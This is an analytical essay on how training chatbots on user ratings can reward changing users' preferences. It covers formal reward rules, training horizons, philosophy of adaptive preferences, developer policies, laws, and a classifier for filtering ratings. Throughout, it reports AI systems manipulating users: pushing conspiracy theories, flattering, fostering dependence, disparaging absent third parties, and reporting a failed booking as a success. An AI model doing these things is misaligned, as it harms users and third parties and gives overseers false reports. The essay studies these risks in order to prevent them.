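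Most people would probably side with Bob's natural state, but they can't justify that from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. When tired, she scores a nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, any rule that uses only the scores and probabilities must treat them alike. To treat them differently, a developer needs other information, such as whether the change came from exercise or from false claims.

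Real-time reward can favour a change that a person opposes both before and after it happens. In another example, the person first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, then scores them at 25 and 20 once influenced. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, however, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher because the influenced person scores everything higher, as someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot might. Adding the scores assumes that a point means the same in both states, which the ratings can't establish.

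### Eight rules and where they fail

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules on these and other cases. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. In another, a recommender can show clickbait, which pleases users at first but leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations.

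Some of the rules compare the system with a policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. In the table, n_t(θ) is the probability that the person would be in state θ at step t under that policy.

| Rule | What training aims for | Reason for it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest sum of R(θ_t, t), with each step scored by the person's state at the time | The person living through a moment should judge it | It converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
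| Final reward | Highest sum of R(θ_H, t), with every step scored by the person's last state | People often judge better in hindsight | It converts Bob even with a one-step horizon, because the converted Bob gives 100 and the natural Bob only 10 |
| Initial reward | Highest sum of R(θ_0, t), with every step scored by the person's first state | If later changes of mind don't count, the model should have no reason to cause them | It locks Bob in if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
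| Natural-shifts reward | Highest sum of n_t(θ) × R(θ, t) over all steps and states | People's views should develop as they would have without the AI | It still makes Derek a poet and still shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest sum of R(θ_t, t) among policies that leave the person's cognitive states as they would have been without the AI | This rules out influence entirely | It also rules out good influence, and in most of the examples only inaction remains |
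| Myopic reward | Highest R(θ_t, t) for the present step alone | A model that ignores the future has no reason to change it | It shows clickbait, and keeps feeding theories to Bob if he already believes them |
| Privileged reward | Highest sum of R(θ*, t), where θ* is a state that the developer considers correct | If one state of mind is trustworthy, it should decide | Someone has to choose θ*, and choosing Derek's ambitious state still makes him unhappy |
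| ParetoUD | A policy that every state scores at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | No version of the person should be worse off than without the AI | It permits only inaction for Bob and Diana |

Initial reward works badly for Derek because the life he wants most at first will change him. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps him a poet because only his earlier self's scores count.

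The assistant changes Derek only as a side effect, but Carroll and colleagues still count this as an influence incentive. They say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states the person might pass through. An objective creates an influence incentive if this is true of every policy π* that maximises it:

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

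This definition applies whether or not the change is intended, and whether or not it is good. For example, an objective that led a chatbot to cure people's phobias would also create an influence incentive.

### Acting only when every version of the person agrees

ParetoUD, the last rule in the table, allows influence that is unambiguously desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give policy π over H steps. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

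EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every state θ that the person could reach.

The rule then picks a permitted policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that any other permitted policy that is better according to one state is worse according to another.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

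If the system shows Bob theories at k of the H steps, the total reward, evaluated from his natural state, is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k. Doing nothing gives a total of 10H, so the system should not show him even one theory. The same calculation rules out even a single nudge for Diana.

The rule can forbid an action because the user would object to it in just one of the states that some policy could bring about, including states that only a badly behaved model would cause. Suppose the system could show Bob a sound article debunking a conspiracy theory. The rule could forbid this if he would resent the article as a conspiracy theorist, even though he isn't one and might never become one. It could likewise forbid advising a manic user to sleep because he would resent the advice while manic, even though he would welcome it once he was well.

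Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies this rule, which would make the rule trivial. Taylor's case is a counterexample. Taylor prefers either career to inaction in every state, so inaction is not Pareto efficient. But Kanwal and Tran are probably right that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, a developer may need to reconsider whether to build the system.

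### How far ahead training looks

Influencing Bob increases the model's total reward only if training counts rewards at least three steps ahead. A short horizon can prevent some kinds of influence, but not all. If a manipulation takes 20 steps, a model can't learn it from training that counts rewards over only ten. Even when the model could finish the manipulation in time, a short horizon may leave too few steps for the later gains to exceed the reward lost at the start.

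Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a person with two possible cognitive states, θ_A at the start and θ_B after an influencing action. The setting has finitely many states and actions, nothing is random, and the person can't return to θ_A. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step under policy π, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ:

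r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × [R(θ_0, 0) + … + R(θ_{h−1}, h − 1)] as h → ∞.

Let s_0 be the first world state, s_B the world state just after the influencing action, and Π_A the set of policies that never take that action. The theorem says that if, for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s_0, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π_A in Π_A, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once H is large enough.

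If the changed person can be kept happier with the system, on average, than the unchanged person ever could be, and training looks far enough ahead, then every optimal policy will change the person. The proof works because the loss from making the change is fixed, while the benefit keeps accumulating. Bob's case is slightly different because he can recover, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, influence loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so over H steps it produces a net gain when 90(H − 1) > 110.

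The theorem covers any permanent change that makes a person give higher scores, whether a delusion or a love of mathematics, but not changes that wear off. The horizon it requires may be longer than any developer uses.

Training over a short horizon can also miss the harm that influence does later. Suppose an honest reply scores 5 and a flattering one 8, but after one flattering reply the user is disillusioned and scores everything at 1. Over a single step, flattery scores higher. Over three steps, flattering the user at the start scores 10 in total and staying honest scores 15. The best policy is to be honest twice and then flatter (5 + 5 + 8 = 18), because training doesn't count what happens after the last step. Carroll and colleagues find the same late switch to influence in their clickbait example. It disappears if the system makes a new plan at every step and always looks at least two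 steps ahead.

YouTube reportedly explored recommenders with longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but such a recommender might also learn how to make its users addicted.

The value of influence can also rise and then fall as the horizon grows. In another example, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative.

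| Horizon in steps | Total from leaving the person alone | Total from influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user yields more reward only with horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no problem with either and might wrongly conclude that 10 was safe.

### Which rule common practices resemble

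Carroll and colleagues also worked out which rule each common training method most resembles. They assumed that the system can infer the user's cognitive state from the available information, that people in the same state react the same way, and that training covers enough kinds of people and situations.

Users who give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as it arrives judge it by their preferences at that moment. Training that adds up these ratings over a conversation resembles real-time reward. Training that considers only the next reply, as is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is closer to myopic reward. A myopic model wouldn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would encourage his beliefs if he already were one. Similarly, Williams and colleagues simulated gameable users, many of whom wanted harmful encouragement from the start. This helps explain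 why the model could learn to exploit them without planning over long conversations.

A single rating at the end of a conversation resembles final reward, because users judge the early replies after the later ones have influenced them. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, a user whose delusion Claude had confirmed might therefore still have been deluded when they rated the whole exchange. Annotators' ratings have a similar but smaller weakness, because each reply can persuade the annotator before they judge it.

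**Retention.** A developer might predict which reply will make a user most likely to be active in 30 days, then send that reply. The prediction, Q̂(s, a), estimates the long-term result of giving reply a in situation s, even though the system chooses only one reply at a time. The developer deploys a policy that picks the reply with the highest Q̂, collects new data and updates the predictions to produce the next policy. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeating this cycle is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard method of finding the policy with the best long-term result. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving as if training had looked a full 30 days ahead, which resembles real-time reward with a long horizon. In practice, poor predictions and changes in the user population may weaken this effect.

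Initial reward corresponds to learning a user's preferences once, then training over long simulated conversations. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them.

Retraining can cause another problem in short-sighted systems. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses a loop in which the policy's outputs affect the data used to train the next reward model. If policy training ignores this effect, the process can settle at a misaligned equilibrium. A developer therefore has to consider how the policy changes both its users and its reward model.

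The correspondences are approximate, and real systems mix ratings from many people in different states. The eight rules also assume that the developer knows every state a person could reach and how the AI's actions would lead there. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even complete knowledge doesn't settle which preferences should count. They are right about the question of principle, but their examples show only that each rule can fail. A developer can't use them to estimate how often it would.

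### What "no AI" means for a daily user

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. That is easiest to imagine for someone who has never used a chatbot. For a woman who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year, "doing nothing" could mean that it stops answering tonight, that she had never used it, that she had spent those evenings with friends, or that the developer leaves the current version unchanged.

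If the baseline is the current version, her existing dependence counts as natural. A new version that encouraged her to see friends might change her preferences, in which case constrained real-time reward would rule it out.

ParetoUD can become too permissive if the baseline is the chatbot suddenly going silent. Suppose every cognitive state she could reach would score losing the chatbot at −50. A clingy chatbot that some of these states score at −20 and others at 30 would then be unambiguously desirable, because every state scores it above −50. If her dependent state scores it above every alternative, it is also Pareto efficient. ParetoUD would therefore permit a chatbot that keeps her dependent, even though it forbids nearly everything for Bob.

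If the baseline is a life in which she never used the chatbot, the developer can't observe it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out the same problem for recommender systems and uses simulations, in which outcomes with and without the recommender can both be observed. Developers can still measure average effects by withholding a product from randomly chosen people. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But the experiment measured the effects of stopping, which may differ from the effects of never having started.

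Researchers who study social media often compare a recommendation algorithm with a feed in reverse chronological order, though some compare it with random recommendations or with not using the platform at all. Chatbots have no equally obvious neutral version to use for comparison.

Resetting the baseline for each new plan creates another problem. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and the system uses natural-shifts reward over three days. Without the AI, he would be a conspiracy theorist today and in his natural state for the next two days. The best plan is to show him theories today and then stop, for a total reward of 100 + 10 + 10. But seeing theories today keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so a system that makes a new plan each day starts from the same position every time, chooses the same plan, and never stops showing him theories.

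### Formal work since 2024

Kanwal and Tran let the developer choose a baseline that suits the product, such as a human tutor for an educational chatbot. They propose limiting how far a chatbot may move people's preferences from that baseline. In their model, θ_t stands only for the person's preferences at step t, and beliefs are a separate variable. Let π_0 be the baseline policy, E the average over possible interactions, and d a measure of distance between preference states. The gap at step t is

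Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π_0]).

No single gap may exceed a limit δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over all steps may not exceed a budget B. If users' average preference for a chatbot over human company is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points above the baseline in three successive weekly surveys, the gaps add up to 0.6, which would exceed a budget of 0.5.

This is more flexible than a ban on influence, but the sum counts a lasting change again at every step, so a user who permanently loses the desire to smoke keeps using up the budget, just as a dependent user does. Comparing averages can also miss changes in opposite directions. If a chatbot is equally likely to increase or decrease someone's desire for company by the same amount, the average preference doesn't change and the measured gap is zero.

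Kanwal and Tran deal with beliefs in a separate constraint, which requires that factual errors affecting a person's preferences not increase on average. One way to measure error is the squared difference between the person's stated probability and the truth. An undecided user has an error of 0.25. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, constant flattery left such a user almost certain of a falsehood in half of the conversations. Even if she becomes equally certain of the truth in the other half, her average error rises to about 0.5, which breaks the constraint. But the constraint doesn't resolve disputes about values, such as whether Derek should become a poet.

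Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the measure of distance for others to choose. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or other harm.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how far ahead the user has to look. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a reflective side of the user decides whether to engage and an impulsive side determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and learns from the user's choices. Suppose a flattering chatbot mode keeps a user engaged for ten minutes on average and a more useful one for four. For the flattering mode to yield less engagement, she must accept it less than 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time she refuses, she loses whatever value the flattering conversation would have had.

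Shirali proves that this is worth doing only for users who plan beyond a critical horizon. The algorithm steers everyone else towards its objective. Letting users signal disinterest in a way that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly shorten the horizon they need. Shirali assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so the result doesn't cover someone whose wishes the chatbot has changed. A person in crisis may also be unable to plan that far ahead.

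*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that how a developer should handle moral judgments that shift over time depends on why they shift. Reweighting the data may be appropriate if people have been working out what they think, while training that tolerates noise is a better fit if their answers vary at random. Either cause could produce the same drift in the data, so a developer may not be able to choose the right remedy from ratings alone.

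Some researchers have extended the problem to whole populations. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that an AI system might have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike, because similar preferences could be easier to satisfy. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them and then learn from the reinforced beliefs, which could lock a population into a false belief. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and with differences between people as circumstances change. When AI influences a whole population, the "no AI" baseline is also harder to measure, because someone who has never used a chatbot may still have friends whose views were changed by one.

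## When a developer may discount a user's own rating

The formal rules do not settle which of a person's changing preferences have what Carroll and colleagues call "authority and legitimacy". For example, a woman who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year might give it a sincere thumbs-up for telling her that her old friends never understood her as it does. To leave that rating out of training, a developer needs a good reason and must also be the right party to act on it.

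### Philosophers on changed preferences

Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asks why a society should try to satisfy people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what people could get. He calls such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to want less, and they tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available again. A preference learned by trying both options is more likely to last.

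Suppose the woman began to prefer the chatbot after her friends moved away. On Elster's account, her praise is doubtful if she would prefer friends again once she had some nearby, but sound if she has had both and still prefers the chatbot. A developer who follows him can therefore examine how the preference arose without deciding whether chatbots are worse than friends. But nearly everyone has adjusted their hopes to their circumstances, and a bedridden man's enjoyment of a chatbot is real even if he would rather be out walking. Elster is also asking how much weight a preference should get when someone chooses for a whole society, so his account doesn't imply that anyone may take the chatbot away.

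Harry Frankfurt was much more interested in how a person's desires fit together than in where they came from. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) compares two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on a different desire and feels helpless when he acts on the craving instead. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have taken it anyway.

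Some of the Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues tried to manage without the chatbot but came back. They resemble the unwilling addict, so their return visits don't show that they endorse the habit. The woman is more like the willing addict. If she is glad to be someone who prefers the chatbot, Frankfurt's view gives a developer no reason to discount her praise. Critics object that a manipulator could produce both the desire and the gladness about having it, and a chatbot that has spent a year describing their bond as special is in a good position to do both. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, arguing in later work that it doesn't matter what caused a person to identify with a desire. Elster thinks the cause matters a great deal, so the two disagree about the users whose ratings a developer most needs to classify.

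Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences" is about combining many people's preferences, which is closer to a developer's problem. He argues that if we count preferences because we respect people, that same respect gives us reasons to leave some preferences out. He distinguishes between filtering preferences before counting them and limiting the results afterwards, as constitutional rights do. A developer can likewise drop the woman's rating, or forbid the chatbot to disparage people's friends no matter how many users enjoy it.

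Goodin also observes that people often filter their own preferences when they take part in a collective decision. A developer could therefore ask the woman whether the chatbot should talk to other lonely people the same way. She might say no even though she liked the reply, and her answer would be more relevant to training than her thumbs-up.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that she owes her promise to the young man and that his older self can't release her from it. Parfit argues that the psychological connections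 between a person's past and future come in degrees, so people may relate to a distant self somewhat as they relate to someone else.

On this view, the woman who gives a thumbs-up speaks for herself tonight, and with less authority for the person who signed up a year ago or the person who will look back on it. The view doesn't settle which of them a developer should obey. The nobleman had at least appointed someone to hold him to his word, and Alice did something similar when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for junk food. The woman with the companion chatbot left no such instruction, so a developer acting for her earlier self would have to guess what she wanted.

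L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about experiences that teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but perhaps only because the change makes people enjoy being vampires. The woman may know something that annotators don't, if none of them has relied on a chatbot through a bad year. But the experience may also have changed the standards she judges it by.

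Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Users seldom face that choice in advance. For example, someone who opens a chatbot for help with a tax return has not decided to find out what it is like to depend on one.

None of these accounts justifies a developer discarding sincere praise merely because the person giving it is dependent. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory of changing selves. But unlike a friend, a company that processes millions of ratings doesn't know the person or have to face them afterwards.

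### The case against second-guessing users

People can have good reasons to want comfort or to let someone else decide. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults sometimes enter relationships where they hand over authority, and that people can lose a skill without being worse off, as when GPS replaces navigation by the stars. They also suggest that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Some of the users they studied called the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this may have been role-play that the users enjoyed and could stop at any time, even though it looks alarming in a transcript.

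Vulnerable people also have a long history of not being believed. Doctors sometimes attribute a psychiatric patient's chest pain to the psychiatric illness and miss the heart disease. A developer can make the same mistake with ratings. Suppose a woman writes that her husband tracks her phone and has turned her family against her. She may be deluded, or she may be accurately describing domestic abuse. If the chatbot helps her plan to leave and she gives it a thumbs-up, a developer who treats stories of persecution as a sign of illness will discard the rating. If this happens often enough, later models will learn less about helping people who are being abused.

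Developers also have money at stake. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced tests of advertising on its free and $8-a-month plans in January 2026, after internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and argues that relevant offers are valuable to people close to a decision. A company in this position has a reason to keep the lonely woman's thumbs-up, because it benefits if she returns. It also has reasons to discard other ratings, such as complaints about advertisements or praise for frank medical advice that could lead to a lawsuit.

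The best-documented failure so far came from trusting ratings too much. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it gave more weight to good performance metrics than to staff members' unease. This is a reason to let staff sometimes overrule the metrics, though it doesn't show that they would use that power well.

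Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who believe they speak for people's "real" selves can feel entitled to ignore what those people say. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering the user, even with good intentions. A developer who decides which of a user's approving ratings reflect their true values could also disempower them, though less directly.

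### Dropping a rating and restricting a choice

These objections apply fully to a developer who cuts someone off or overrides their decisions, but much less to one who only declines to train on a rating. A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased one person, but training on it also helps determine how the chatbot will answer everyone else. The woman knows best what pleased her, but that gives her no special authority over how the chatbot should talk to a stranger whose friends have just moved away. Similarly, a hospital can respect one patient's refusal of a treatment without using it to decide what to offer the next patient.

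If the developer drops her rating, she can still talk to the chatbot that evening and approve of whatever she likes. She loses only a small influence on later versions. Retiring a model needs a stronger justification than dropping a rating, because it takes away an option users have. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), people who preferred that model could no longer choose it there.

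The distinction has limits, however. One missing rating hardly matters, but a developer that regularly drops the ratings of housebound people will build a chatbot to suit everyone else, even though housebound people remain free to use it. The distinction also nearly disappears if the developer trains a separate model for each user. The woman's ratings would then affect only her own chatbot, and to justify ignoring them, the developer would have to claim to know better than she does what is good for her.

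A setting can satisfy some personal tastes without training the model to apply them to everyone. ChatGPT users can already choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness should change only when a user explicitly asks, so that the change stays visible. The woman could get a warmer chatbot this way. She might still choose the setting because she was dependent, but her choice would not make the chatbot warmer to anyone else.

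### The comparison with mental capacity

Doctors and social workers in England and Wales often have to decide whether to act on what a person says they want. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to assume that people can make their own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice. The Act's official notes mention a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work. Derby City Council's public guide, also titled *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, adds that capacity concerns a specific decision at a particular time.

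A developer could adopt much of this. It would presume that a rating is sound, and would not treat loneliness, odd tastes or a psychiatric diagnosis as proof otherwise. It would discount a user's ratings only on particular subjects and for particular periods, instead of blacklisting the user. The man who believed he had a billion-pound brain could have rated a restaurant suggestion well on the same day. Practicable steps might include showing a user a fact the chatbot left out, or asking what they liked about the reply.

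But capacity law covers only some compromised ratings. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. A traveller whose chatbot has concealed a failed booking has no such impairment. Alice doesn't have one either and, as far as anyone can tell, the woman with the companion doesn't.

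The procedures differ too. An assessor can meet the person and ask questions, and a court can review the assessment. A developer usually has only a transcript, and users can't object if they never learn that the developer has ignored their ratings.

The stakes are also lower. A finding of incapacity can let other people decide where someone lives or what treatment they receive, so the law requires the finding to be more likely right than wrong. Suppose that training on a compromised rating does harm h to other users, and that dropping a sound one loses value v. If p is the probability that the rating is compromised, dropping it does more good than harm on average when

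p × h > (1 − p) × v, or p > v / (v + h).

If the harm is ten times the value lost, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. But about ten in eleven ratings just above that threshold would be sound. If most of those ratings came from abused women or people with a psychiatric diagnosis, the developer would repeatedly disbelieve the same people, a harm this calculation leaves out.

The English law of undue influence is a closer match for dependence. If a patient gives her doctor a gift large enough to call for an explanation, a court can set it aside, even if she was of sound mind, unless he shows that she gave it freely. This is because he was in a position to influence her. A developer is in a similar position, since it benefits from the user's approval and its product may have produced that approval. If a chatbot has told a user that it loves her or that her friends don't understand her, it could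 be fair to require the developer to show that her later ratings would have been the same without those messages.

This also partly addresses the worry about disbelieving vulnerable people. The developer would be discounting the rating because of what its own chatbot did, and would not need to judge her mental state. But the comparison doesn't help with a user who was manic before the conversation began, because the developer can discount his rating only by judging his condition.

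### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave, says Claude should treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them, and should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support while showing that it cares about their having other people to turn to.

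This test is close to Frankfurt's and has the same weakness, because a year of influence can shape a person's reflection as well as their desires. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off, but the man with the billion-pound brain presumably did. They offer more useful guidance on means of influence, saying that Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on the common human view that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are corrosive, and that moralising is disrespectful. People who disagree about whether anyone should befriend a chatbot may still agree that it shouldn't turn users against their friends.

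In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) prohibits relationships that undermine a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human ones. Users can't switch this rule off. If a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may answer warmly but may not claim to feel a special connection too and to see the user as others never could. In Goodin's terms, OpenAI is limiting the results, regardless of users' ratings. The word "desire" makes the rule strong because it protects a wish for human company that a contented user may no longer have.

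Another example in the Spec goes further than dropping a rating. A user who has gone two nights without sleep feels incredible and close to universal truths, and asks for cheap flights to Iceland for the next day. The model should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, and OpenAI classes a list of flights as a violation. The user's few sentences would not establish incapacity in English law, but the model is withholding help rather than making the decision for them, since they can find a flight elsewhere. OpenAI also tells the model to respect users' final decisions, and the example shows how hard it is to do that while protecting the user. OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly to add guidance on teenagers, and its summaries of those updates list no change to either rule.

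OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and expects that those it helps will subscribe. But dependent users return too, and OpenAI can't identify them from their visits alone.

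By March 2026, OpenAI was saying that the Model Spec commits it to optimise for user benefit, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The October 2025 version of the relevant section mentioned revenue but not time on site. The new wording lets OpenAI decide which time on site is beneficial.

OpenAI has asked more than 90 physicians to help it work out how to evaluate long conversations. Physicians can recognise mania in a transcript, but their training doesn't qualify them to say whether a lonely person should prefer a chatbot to her friends. OpenAI is reluctant to make such judgments itself, arguing that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality" very broadly. But a developer that trains on ratings has to make some of these judgments, because counting every rating equally is also a decision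 about whose approval matters.

Rules about a chatbot's replies do not settle when a developer may discount a user's rating. A developer can forbid a chatbot to foster dependence and still train it on the ratings of dependent people, which reward the behavior the rule forbids.

### Laws on engagement

Early US laws on companion chatbots rely mostly on notices and crisis procedures, and neither New York's nor California's restricts which ratings a developer may train on. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol and, for users the operator knows to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. Before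 passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would have made operators take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging them to use the product more.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such distortion by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, so they might apply to a chatbot that learned from ratings to exploit dependent users. However, the ban on manipulation refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes techniques a chatbot learned without anyone intending it to. It is also unclear whether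 loneliness counts as a social situation.

### People who never rate

A conversation can also harm people who take no part in it and so cannot rate it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude, having heard only one side, called people in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote romantic messages for the user over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and advised the user on how many hours to wait before sending them and on psychological manipulation tactics.

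The arguments against paternalism don't apply to a user's rating of how a chatbot treats her partner. Even if she is well informed and thinking clearly, her right to run her own life doesn't make her the judge of how the chatbot should treat someone else.

Suppose a user has quarrelled with a man and rates two replies about him. She gives 0.9 to a reply that calls him a narcissist and 0.7 to one that asks how he might describe the quarrel. If he could rate them too, he might give 0.1 and 0.7. The second reply would then have the higher average, 0.7 against 0.5, but training on her ratings alone favours the first. Weighting some users' ratings more than others' can't correct this, because he isn't a user, so there is no rating from him to weight.

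A developer also can't simply add an imagined rating from the partner, because a violent husband would give a terrible rating to the reply that helped his wife leave. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on principles instead. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help a user think through the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider the wellbeing of people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. But the other side in a negotiation can speak up, whereas an annotator judging a reply on an absent partner's behalf would have read only the user's account of the quarrel.

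## Filtering and reweighting ratings

Once a developer has decided that some ratings should not count, it has to find them and choose how to handle them. It can drop a rating, lower its weight, cap each user's total weight, replace the rating with another judge's score, or keep only complaints. Each option works for only some causes of compromised ratings, and each discards some good information.

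### Dropping ratings

A developer can drop all three kinds of compromised rating if it can recognise them. Recognising them is easiest when the product's logs contain the information the user lacked. For example, if a booking tool returned an error but the chatbot reported success, a simple rule can discard the user's thumbs-up without anyone having to judge the user's state of mind. Mania and dependence show mainly in what people write, so the developer needs a classifier to look for them.

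Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations. Suppose 300,000 conversations each have a rating, and a classifier flags 90% of the conversations that show severe vulnerability (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Severely vulnerable | Not severely vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 14,950 | 15,850 |
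| Not flagged | 100 | 284,050 | 284,150 |

Fewer than 6% of the flags are correct. The classifier has a low error rate, but vulnerable users are so rare that false flags far outnumber correct ones.

This may be acceptable if the developer only drops ratings. It loses 5% of the ratings from users who are not severely vulnerable, while severely vulnerable users' share of the ratings used falls from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 2,800. Dropping every flagged rating is worthwhile if a compromised rating does more than about 17 times as much harm as a sound one does good. But vulnerable people can rate accurately too. If half of the 900 were praising a chatbot that had really helped them, the threshold would be about 34 times.

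The false flags would also fall mostly on certain subjects, because a conversation about bereavement or an abusive husband looks more like a crisis than one about spreadsheets. If 20,000 of the conversations were about such subjects and 10,000 of those were falsely flagged, the developer would lose at least half of its sound ratings on those subjects.

Using the same flags to restrict people would be much worse. If the developer ended flagged users' sessions early or switched off their chatbot's memory, it would restrict users in 14,950 wrongly flagged conversations along with 900 correctly flagged ones. Users never notice a missing rating, but they would notice these restrictions, and some would learn to hide their distress. A second classifier could recheck the flagged conversations. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 810 correct flags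 and 750 false ones would remain. But two classifiers that read the same words will probably share many mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

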